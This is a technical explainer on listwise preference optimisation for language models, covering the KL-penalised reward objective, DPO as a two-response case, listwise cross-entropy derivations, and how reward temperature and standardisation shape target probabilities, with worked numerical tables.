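# Listwise preference optimisation: softmax losses over several graded responses and how their gradients move probability

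## Graded responses, likelihoods and the pairwise starting point

Listwise preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on several graded responses to the same prompt. The grade, or reward, is a number from a person, another model or an automatic check. Training converts the rewards into target probabilities over the list and the model's likelihoods into probabilities over the same list, then adjusts the model to bring the two sets closer together. The methods are part of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. They extend pairwise methods, which use one preferred and one rejected response at a time, and their central loss comes from research on ranking search results.

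### The likelihood of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and repeating this step produces a whole response. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

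$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its likelihood is 0.1. The natural logarithms of the token probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, which add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1.

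Sums of logarithms are necessary in practice. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a likelihood below $10^{-48}$ but a log-likelihood of about −112.

### Softmax, cross-entropy and KL divergence

A softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities. It exponentiates each number and divides by the total:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j}}.$$

A softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing the scores by a temperature before exponentiating changes how concentrated the probabilities are. A temperature of 0.5 gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

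The softmax depends only on differences between scores. Log-likelihoods of −40, −41 and −42 give the same probabilities (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09) as scores of 2, 1 and 0, even though the model would generate any of those three responses less than once in $10^{17}$ attempts. Probabilities over a list compare the listed responses with one another and don't measure how often the model produces any of them.

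Cross-entropy measures how badly one set of probabilities $p$ predicts outcomes that follow another set $q$:

$$H(q,p)=-\sum_i q_i\log p_i.$$

Suppose the target $q$ puts 0.9 on one response and 0.1 on another, and the model's probabilities $p$ are 0.5 and 0.5. The cross-entropy is 0.69. It cannot reach zero by any choice of $p$, because the target itself is uncertain; the best choice, $p=q$, still leaves 0.33. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, subtracts that unavoidable part:

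$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}=H(q,p)-H(q,q).$$

In the example, the divergence is 0.37. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. With a fixed target, lowering the cross-entropy is the same as lowering this divergence. Swapping the arguments gives a different value, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = 0.51$. The forward KL, from target to model, averages the log ratio over the target's probabilities, while the reverse KL averages over the model's.

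### Maximising reward near a reference model

Developers who train a model on rewards rarely want the highest reward at any price. The usual goal is a high average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

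The constant $\alpha$ sets how heavily the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without the penalty the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. The best distribution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and renormalises:

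$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\alpha}.$$

The proof takes one line in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). Solving the formula for the reward gives $r=\alpha\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\alpha\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model, and what remains is

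$$-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\alpha\log Z(x).$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest where the divergence is zero, at $\pi=\pi^*$. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers on language models largely rediscovered the exponential form of $\pi^*$, which appeared earlier in the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, in control theory (Kappen, 2005; Todorov, 2007) and in Ziebart's maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (2010).

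A toy case with only three possible responses makes the trade visible.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Solution at α = 1 | Solution at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At α = 1, the solution scores 0.77 on the penalised objective, while staying at the reference scores 0.50. Always answering C receives the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 2.30, so it scores −0.30.

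Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real responses, because the sum runs over every string the model could produce. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens. In principle the sum can be estimated from samples, since $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ over the reference model's responses, but rare responses with high rewards can dominate that average. In the toy case at α = 0.5, response C accounts for two thirds of $Z$ although the reference model produces it one time in ten. A small sample that missed C would put $Z$ near 3.1, compared with its true value of 8.3. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore treats the formula as an idealised calculation that explains the objective, not a procedure to carry out. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by sampling responses from the current model, scoring them and adjusting the model step by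 step, while direct methods eliminate it algebraically.

### Bradley–Terry and direct preference optimisation

Much of the feedback on language models consists of comparisons: a person reads two responses and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to hidden rewards. It sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ to

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

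This is a softmax over two items. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) exploits this property.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the expression for the reward in terms of $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For two responses to one prompt, the term $\alpha\log Z(x)$ is identical, so it vanishes from the difference of their rewards. They substitute that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and put the trainable model in the place of $\pi^*$. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

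$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Every quantity in the pairwise loss is a log-likelihood that a model can compute directly. Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling during the run.

Rafailov and colleagues use one constant, $\beta$, both to weight the penalty for departing from the reference model in the objective and to multiply the log-likelihood ratios in the loss. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) uses two constants, a reward temperature $\alpha$ that divides explicit rewards and a score scale $\beta$ that multiplies log-likelihood ratios. The distinction matters only when the data contain explicit rewards, which DPO's data do not.

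The loss depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model, so a response gets no advantage from having been likely at the start. For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the preferred response's log-likelihood from −40 to −38 and lowers the rejected response's from −35 to −38. The log-likelihood ratios are then +2 and −3, and the scaled difference between them is 0.5. The loss therefore falls from 0.69 to 0.47, even though the model now assigns the two responses equal likelihood.

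DPO spread quickly once practitioners had worked out how to run it. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of the same course that the paper came out in May 2023 and that people found suitable data and settings around that autumn, when models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 prompted much further work.

The Bradley–Terry assumption is convenient, but human preferences do not always satisfy it. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point to cycles, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and to raters who want different things. For the second problem, they cite a result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mixture of preferences in a population of raters, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

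### From a list to a pair, and what goes missing

Suppose a data set holds four responses to a prompt, with rewards of 0.9 (A), 0.8 (B), 0.3 (C) and 0.1 (D). DPO's loss compares two responses at a time and does not use their reward values. According to Chen and colleagues, the usual approach was to pair the best response with a random one of the others and discard the rest.

If the draw picks D, the model trains on A over D without using B, a response almost as good as A. Drawing B is arguably worse. B becomes the rejected response, so training lowers its likelihood relative to A's, just as it would have lowered D's, and the two poor responses go unused. Training on all six pairs includes every response, but it treats A over B, a gap of 0.1, the same as A over D, a gap of 0.8.

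| Data kept for training | Responses used | Pairwise orderings known | Sizes of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, A over D | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | lost |
| All six pairs | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | lost |
| The ranking A, B, C, D | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | lost |
| The four rewards | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | kept |

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with two lists of three labels, one of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and one of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Any method that uses only the order of the responses treats these lists identically. But a softmax of the labels at a temperature of 0.1 turns the first list into 0.99, 0.01 and almost 0, and the second into 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Liu and colleagues also note that ties are common in ranking data, and a method based on strict order has to rank one tied response above another even though the graders did not.

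Whether the gaps between grades can be trusted depends on the grader. Zhao observes that a rater may be unable to say whether an answer merits 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better. Such a rater's rewards order the answers reliably, but the gaps between them are noisy, and a loss that uses the gaps will fit some of that noise. This is less of a problem with automatic checkers. A program that runs unit tests, or compares a final answer with a known one, gives the same grade every time, though often only a pass or a fail.

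### Where lists come from

People produce lists when they rank several responses in one sitting. Liu and colleagues explain the practice by noting that a rater who has already read a long prompt can judge another response to it with little extra effort. Generating several responses to one prompt is also computationally efficient. Reward models, networks trained on human comparisons to predict a grade, can score any number of responses, and so can general-purpose language models acting as judges. Automatic checkers can do the same for tasks with verifiable answers.

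Grading also needs fewer additional judgements than pairwise comparison as the list gets longer. A list of $K$ responses needs $K$ rewards, whereas comparing each response with every other takes $K(K-1)/2$ judgements. Four responses need 4 rewards or 6 comparisons, eight need 8 or 28, and sixteen need 16 or 120. These figures overstate the saving when the rater is consistent, because a consistent rater can sort a list without comparing every pair. Liu and colleagues trained on lists but still compared every pair, to get better-founded labels. They sampled eight responses per prompt, compared them with a pairwise reward model, and used each response's average probability of winning as its label.

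### Origins in document ranking

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) explains that each item therefore has a positive worth, and people choose it with probability equal to its worth divided by the total worth of the available items. Writing each worth as the exponential of a score turns this rule into a softmax. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined probabilities over whole orderings and applied them to voting data. The resulting Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking by repeated choice from the remaining items, and with two items it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

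These ideas found a practical use in search engines, which must order documents by relevance to a query. By the mid-2000s, researchers commonly trained ranking systems on pairs of documents. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, objected that ranking is a prediction about a list and proposed training on whole lists. Their method, ListNet, applies a softmax to the scores to get each item's "top one probability", the chance that it comes first. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, describe ListNet's loss as the cross-entropy between a distribution derived from the true relevance labels and one derived from the predicted scores. Liu and colleagues adapt the method to language models by treating the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents, with the scaled log-likelihood ratio from DPO as each response's score. ListNet's loss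 then becomes the listwise cross-entropy loss.

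## Two derivations of the listwise cross-entropy loss

For $K$ responses to a prompt $x$, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the listwise cross-entropy loss is

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\log p_i,\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad s_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

ListNet provides the form of this loss, but no reason to think that minimising the loss trains a language model towards the penalised objective of the previous section. Two derivations provide that reason. The first, by Chen and colleagues, treats training as a classification problem. The second, in *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), solves the penalised objective over the sampled responses alone and then fits the model to the solution.

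### Identifying the response from the ideal policy

The classification problem involves a hypothetical list of $K$ responses to a prompt $x$. The response at a random position $\nu$ comes from the ideal policy $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$, which is the exact solution of the penalised objective. The other $K-1$ responses come from the reference model. The task is to identify $\nu$ from the responses and their rewards.

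If that position is $\nu$, the probability of the whole list is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_K\mid\nu)=\pi^*(y_\nu\mid x)\prod_{i\neq\nu}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)=\frac{\pi^*(y_\nu\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_\nu\mid x)}\prod_{i=1}^{K}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x).$$

The last product is the same for every $\nu$, and every position had the same prior probability, $1/K$. Both factors cancel in Bayes' rule. The ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is $e^{r/\alpha}/Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ cancels too:

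$$P(\nu\mid y_1,\dots,y_K)=\frac{\pi^*(y_\nu\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_\nu\mid x)}{\sum_j\pi^*(y_j\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x)}=\frac{e^{r_\nu/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}=q_\nu.$$

The answer depends on the rewards and on nothing else. (The proposition in the main text of Chen and colleagues leaves out $\alpha$, but the proof in their appendix includes it.)

In the toy case of the previous section, with $\alpha=1$, a list containing A, B and C once each gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. C is the most likely candidate, even though the ideal policy produces B slightly more often (0.38 against 0.34). The reference model rarely produces C, so C's presence in the list is stronger evidence that it came from the ideal policy.

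Replacing $\pi^*$ with a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}e^{s}$ in the same calculation gives the trainable model's probability $p_i$ that response $i$ is the ideal one. These probabilities are the softmax of the scores. Maximum-likelihood training minimises $-\log p_\nu$, where $\nu$ is the position of the ideal response. Averaging this over $\nu$ with probabilities $q_i$ gives $-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$.

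One gap remains, because nobody has samples from $\pi^*$. A list with an ideal response planted in it has a different probability from a list that the reference model wrote by itself. The ratio of the two probabilities is

$$c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_j/\alpha}}{Z(x)}.$$

Training on lists from the reference model therefore optimises the original classification objective if each list's loss is multiplied by $c$. In the toy case, a list of B and C should count about 2.7 times as much as a list of A and B. Computing $c$ requires $Z(x)$, which Chen and colleagues estimate as the average of $e^{r_j/\alpha}$ over the list. This estimate makes $c$ equal to 1 for every list, which gives the loss at the top of this section. The approximation changes how much each list counts, but not the target within it.

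Chen and colleagues named their method InfoNCA after InfoNCE, a loss for picking a genuine item out of a set of random ones. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, proved that under their assumptions this kind of training converges to the right parameters with any number of random items, even one, and becomes as statistically efficient as maximum likelihood as that number grows. At least for that problem, short lists add noise to the estimate but don't prevent it from converging to the right parameters.

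### Maximising reward within the list

Kaddour and Qu and colleagues need no imaginary list. They take $K$ sampled responses and look for the best way to distribute weight among them. With weights $w_i$ that are non-negative and sum to one, the penalised objective becomes

$$\max_w\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i r_i-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,w^0),$$

where $w^0$ is a set of starting weights, taken from the model before the update. Qu and colleagues compute them as a softmax of $\log(\pi_t/\pi_b)$, where $\pi_t$ is the model before the update and $\pi_b$ is the sampling policy. If the same model plays both parts, every log ratio is zero and the starting weights are all $1/K$.

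A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the condition that the weights sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_i$ to zero gives

$$r_i-\alpha\left(\log\frac{w_i}{w^0_i}+1\right)-\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i=\frac{w^0_i\,e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j w^0_j\,e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

The objective is strictly concave, so this solution is the only maximum. With equal starting weights it is exactly the target $q$.

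For rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at $\alpha=1$, equal weights score 1.00 on the restricted objective. Putting all the weight on the best response scores 0.90, because the penalty exceeds the extra reward. The softmax target scores 1.31 and raises the average reward over the list from 1.00 to 1.58. Qu and colleagues prove that moving to the target always raises this average unless the weights already match it. Their guarantee covers only the listed responses, and the average over these can rise without a matching rise in the model's expected reward over all possible responses.

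As the list grows, the restricted problem approaches the full one. Suppose the reference model in the toy case produces ten responses in exact proportion to their probabilities: six copies of A, three of B and one of C. At $\alpha=1$, the target weights summed over copies are 0.28 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.34 for C, the same as in the exact solution. A real sample of ten will usually miss these proportions, and it omits C about a third of the time.

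The second step fits the model to the target by minimising the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Since $q$ stays fixed during the fit, this is the same as minimising the listwise cross-entropy loss, here with $\beta=1$. Both methods then sample new responses from the updated model and repeat the two steps.

Kaddour uses plain log-likelihoods as scores and includes the old model in the target instead, by setting $w^0_i\propto\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)$. When the model matches that target, $\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)$ equals $r_i/\alpha$ plus a constant. Scoring responses relative to the old model, with $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\alpha)$ as the target, gives the same condition, so an exact fit produces the same policy either way.

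### DPO as the two-response case

With two responses and $r_w>r_l$, the target probability of the better one is $\sigma((r_w-r_l)/\alpha)$. For rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, this is 0.52 at $\alpha=1$, 0.73 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha=0.01$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the target tends to 1 for the better response and 0 for the other, and the loss becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_w}}{e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}}=-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l),$$

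which is the DPO loss. Chen and colleagues present DPO as this limit of InfoNCA.

Another connection is closer to how Rafailov and colleagues justified DPO. The Bradley–Terry probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is the two-response target at $\alpha=1$. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, write DPO's average loss over many raters in this form, as a cross-entropy with soft targets. DPO on a pair that every rater judges the same way therefore corresponds to $\alpha\to0$, and DPO on many varied judgements corresponds to $\alpha=1$. This affects where training ends, because the loss with soft targets reaches its minimum at a finite gap between the scores, whereas with targets of exactly 1 and 0 it keeps falling as the gap grows without limit.

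### The lowest value of the loss

The loss is lowest when the scores equal $r/\alpha$ plus a constant. As with any cross-entropy, its minimum is the entropy of the target, not 0 as Chen and colleagues say.

The error matters to anyone reading a training curve. The table uses the four rewards from the previous section: 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. When training starts from the reference model, every score is zero, so each list probability is 0.25 and the loss is $\log 4$, about 1.39.

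| α | Target probabilities | Lowest possible loss | Largest possible fall from 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34, 0.31, 0.19, 0.15 | 1.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.002, 0.0002 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995, 0.00005, ≈ 0, ≈ 0 | 0.0005 | 1.39 |

At $\alpha=1$, a model that fits its targets perfectly still has a loss of 1.33, and the curve looks almost flat. Losses from runs with different reward temperatures are comparable only after subtracting the target's entropy from each.

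### The policy that minimises the loss

Assume that the model can represent any distribution over responses, that the rewards are a fixed function of prompt and response, and that any two responses can appear in a list together. The policy with the lowest average loss is then

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\alpha\beta)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/(\alpha\beta)}}.$$

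To see why, take a single list. Its loss is lowest when $p=q$. Two softmaxes are equal exactly when the differences between their inputs are equal, so the condition is

$$s_i-s_j=\frac{r_i-r_j}{\alpha}\qquad\text{for every pair in the list.}$$

Setting $s(x,y)=r(x,y)/\alpha+C(x)$, with any constant $C(x)$ for each prompt, meets this condition in every possible list, so the average loss reaches its lower bound. Any minimiser must therefore match the target in every list that can occur. Since any two responses can share a list, $s-r/\alpha$ must be the same for all responses to a prompt, which means every minimiser has this form.

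Substituting $s=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ gives $\log\pi_\theta=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+r/(\alpha\beta)+C(x)/\beta$. Exponentiating produces the policy above. The model's probabilities over all possible responses must sum to one, which fixes the constant.

Chen and colleagues give the exponent as $r/\alpha$ because their theorem defines the score without a scale. The loss they train with includes $\beta$, so the exponent becomes $r/(\alpha\beta)$. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove a matching result for a reverse-KL objective. They split the penalty strength between the rewards and the policy and show that the optimum depends only on the product of the two constants. The penalty strength in the original objective therefore corresponds to $\alpha\beta$, not to $\alpha$ alone.

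In the toy case with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the minimiser gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, which matches the earlier solution for a penalty of 0.5. The scores are −1.06, −0.06 and 0.94, exactly 1 apart like the rewards, and their softmax is the target of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

### Dependence on the sampling policy

The classification argument assumed that the reference model wrote the ordinary responses in each list. In practice, they often come from other sources. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with responses from various language models. The proof of the minimiser still applies, because it uses the sampling policy only to establish which lists can occur. A different policy changes how often each list appears, but the same scores minimise the loss on all of them. Setting the factor $c$ to 1, as Chen and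 colleagues did, is harmless for the same reason.

Normalising within the list is essential to this result. A common alternative is weighted likelihood, which sums the responses' log-likelihoods after multiplying each by a weight. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method fits a policy proportional to the sampling policy times the weight. With weights of $e^{r/\alpha}$, it recovers $\pi^*$ only if the responses were sampled from the reference model. If they came from another policy $\mu$, the weights need an extra factor of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\mu$.

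Suppose the sampling policy in the toy case produces A, B and C equally often, and $\alpha=\beta=1$. The table compares the policies that the two losses would fit and gives each policy's value on the penalised objective.

| Loss | A | B | C | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted likelihood, weights $e^{r}$ | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Listwise cross-entropy | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.77 |

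The uncorrected weights lose most of the benefit of training, since the reference model already scores 0.50. More data would not help, because this loss is designed to fit a policy with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a related result for pairs, using plain likelihoods as scores. If the model stores a separate probability for every response, the loss has the same minimiser under any data distribution that covers all pairs, and it has no other stationary point. Weighting some pairs more than others does not change the minimiser, provided the weight does not depend on which response won.

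The coverage condition is hard to meet. Each UltraFeedback prompt has four responses, so the proof fixes the differences between four scores but does not constrain the other strings the model could write. Sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens exclude many responses altogether.

Rescaling rewards separately in each list can also break the result. Kaddour standardises them, subtracting the list's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a list of two responses with different rewards, this produces the same two values whatever the original gap. If three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are compared in pairs, every pair therefore has the same target gap. But the score gap between the best and worst responses must equal the sum of the other two gaps, so no set of scores can satisfy all three pairs, and the sampling policy again affects the outcome. Kaddour's method builds new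 targets from fresh responses in each round, so it does not rely on one minimiser for all lists.

### When the model cannot represent the minimiser

A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and changing the likelihood of one response changes the likelihood of others. If no setting of the parameters matches every target, training reaches a compromise between them. Lists that appear more often then have more influence, so the sampling policy affects the result, as does the choice to set $c$ to 1. Shu and colleagues similarly point out that multiplying all the weights for one prompt by a constant leaves the ideal answer to that prompt unchanged, but a limited model will fit that prompt more closely and others less closely.

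Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can make a model worse, even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, with all three equally likely. Raising the probability of the first response necessarily lowers that of the second, which is the best. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the probability of the first, and the model's expected reward falls below its starting value.

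The next table works this example out for $\beta=2$ and adds training on the full list of three, with $\alpha=1$.

| Training data | θ | Probability of the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Only pairs of the first and third responses | 0.50 | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| All three pairs, equally often | −0.21 | 0.41 | 2.08 |
| Lists of all three responses | −0.34 | 0.45 | 2.13 |

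A list that contains all three responses prevents the reversal here, because every update includes the best one. Longer lists do not remove the underlying problem, though. If the sampling policy rarely produced the second response, the lists would consist mostly of the first and third, and the listwise loss would fail in the same way.

The direction of the divergence also matters when the model is limited. Qu and colleagues show that maximising the restricted objective, like maximising the full one, minimises the reverse KL, whereas minimising the cross-entropy loss minimises the forward KL. The two have the same solution if the model can match the target.

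In the one-parameter example, where the policy cannot match the target exactly, the target probabilities for the full list are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Minimising the forward KL gives 0.15, 0.57 and 0.29, and minimising the reverse KL gives 0.09, 0.66 and 0.25. The reverse KL comes close on the best response but gives the second best too little probability, while the forward KL spreads the error more evenly. Ji and colleagues criticise DPO and other forward-KL methods for this spreading, because a model can give high probability to responses that the ideal policy would seldom produce. Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, prefers the forward KL when rewards are noisy, arguing that concentrating on one response is risky if its high grade may be a mistake.

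## Choosing the target probabilities and the scores

The two derivations fix the form of the loss, but a developer still has to choose how to turn rewards into target probabilities and how to compute the score from the model's likelihoods. Published methods differ on both choices, and some combinations produce almost no gradient on long responses.

### From rewards to target probabilities

The table shows six possible targets for a list of four responses with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

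| Target | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, α = 2 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Softmax, α = 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Softmax, α = 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Softmax of standardised rewards | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Win probabilities divided by their sum | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| One-hot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a softmax, the ratio between two targets depends only on α and the difference between the two rewards. If one response's reward is one point higher, its target is 1.6 times the other's at α = 2, 2.7 times at α = 1 and 7.4 times at α = 0.5. Chen and colleagues describe the choice of α as a trade-off between diversity and optimality. Some developers also add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over several responses. Qu and colleagues show that when the responses come from the current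 model, a bonus of weight γ has the same effect on the target as raising α by γ.

As α approaches zero, the target becomes one-hot. The loss is then −log p for the best response, and the second-best response has the same target probability as the worst.

Liu and colleagues divide each label by the sum of the labels, without an exponential. Their labels are average win probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, whereas a reward of −1 would give a negative probability. The row in the table uses win probabilities calculated from the four rewards with the Bradley–Terry formula, counting 0.5 for each response against itself.

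Labels of this kind cannot produce a sharp target. The two win probabilities in each pair add up to one, so the labels for a list of K responses add up to K/2. A response that is certain to beat all the others has a label of 1 − 1/(2K), so no target probability can exceed (2K − 1)/K². For the lists of eight that Liu and colleagues used, this maximum is 0.23, compared with 0.125 if all responses had equal probability.

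They found the softmax loss uncompetitive and attributed this to dense labels, because the loss works best when only a few items in a list are relevant, as with clicks on search results, whereas most sampled responses are plausible. The cap on the target fits that explanation. But the cap also keeps the target rather flat, so they tested only one kind of target, and a softmax of rewards with a small α might have done better.

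Changing the grading scale affects softmax targets differently from targets made by dividing each reward by the sum of the rewards. Adding 5 to every reward flattens the targets made by division but doesn't change the softmax targets. Multiplying every reward by 10 sharpens the softmax targets, unless α grows by the same factor, and has no effect on the targets made by division.

### Standardising the rewards

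Kaddour standardises rewards so that the target does not depend on the grading scale. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 give the same order as 100, 0 and −100, but at α = 1 the best response gets a target probability of 0.67 with the first set and almost 1 with the second. Subtracting the mean has no effect inside a softmax, so standardising is equivalent to setting α to each list's standard deviation. In the four-response example, that standard deviation is 1.12.

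The drawback, which Kaddour acknowledges, is that a list with one reward of 0.001 and the rest 0 has the same target as a list with one reward of 1 and the rest 0.

This can happen with the reward that Qu and colleagues used for Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. Suppose none of eight responses is correct and only one has the right format. Standardising the rewards gives that wrong answer a target of 0.75, the same as a lone correct answer would receive. With α fixed at 1, its target would be 0.14.

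Adding a constant to the standard deviation before dividing would reduce the effect of the smallest reward gaps on the targets. Suppose the constant is 0.01 and one of eight responses gets a positive reward while the other seven get 0. That response's target would be 0.14 if its reward were 0.001, and still 0.73 if its reward were 1.

Standardising also makes the target depend on the length of the list. If one of K responses succeeds, the gap between its standardised reward and the others is K/√(K − 1). For 8 responses the gap is 3.0, which multiplies the odds of the successful response by 21. For 64 responses it is 8.1, which multiplies them by about 3,200. The next table gives the resulting targets when all responses start with equal weight.

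| Responses in the list | Target for the one success, standardised | Target for the one success, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

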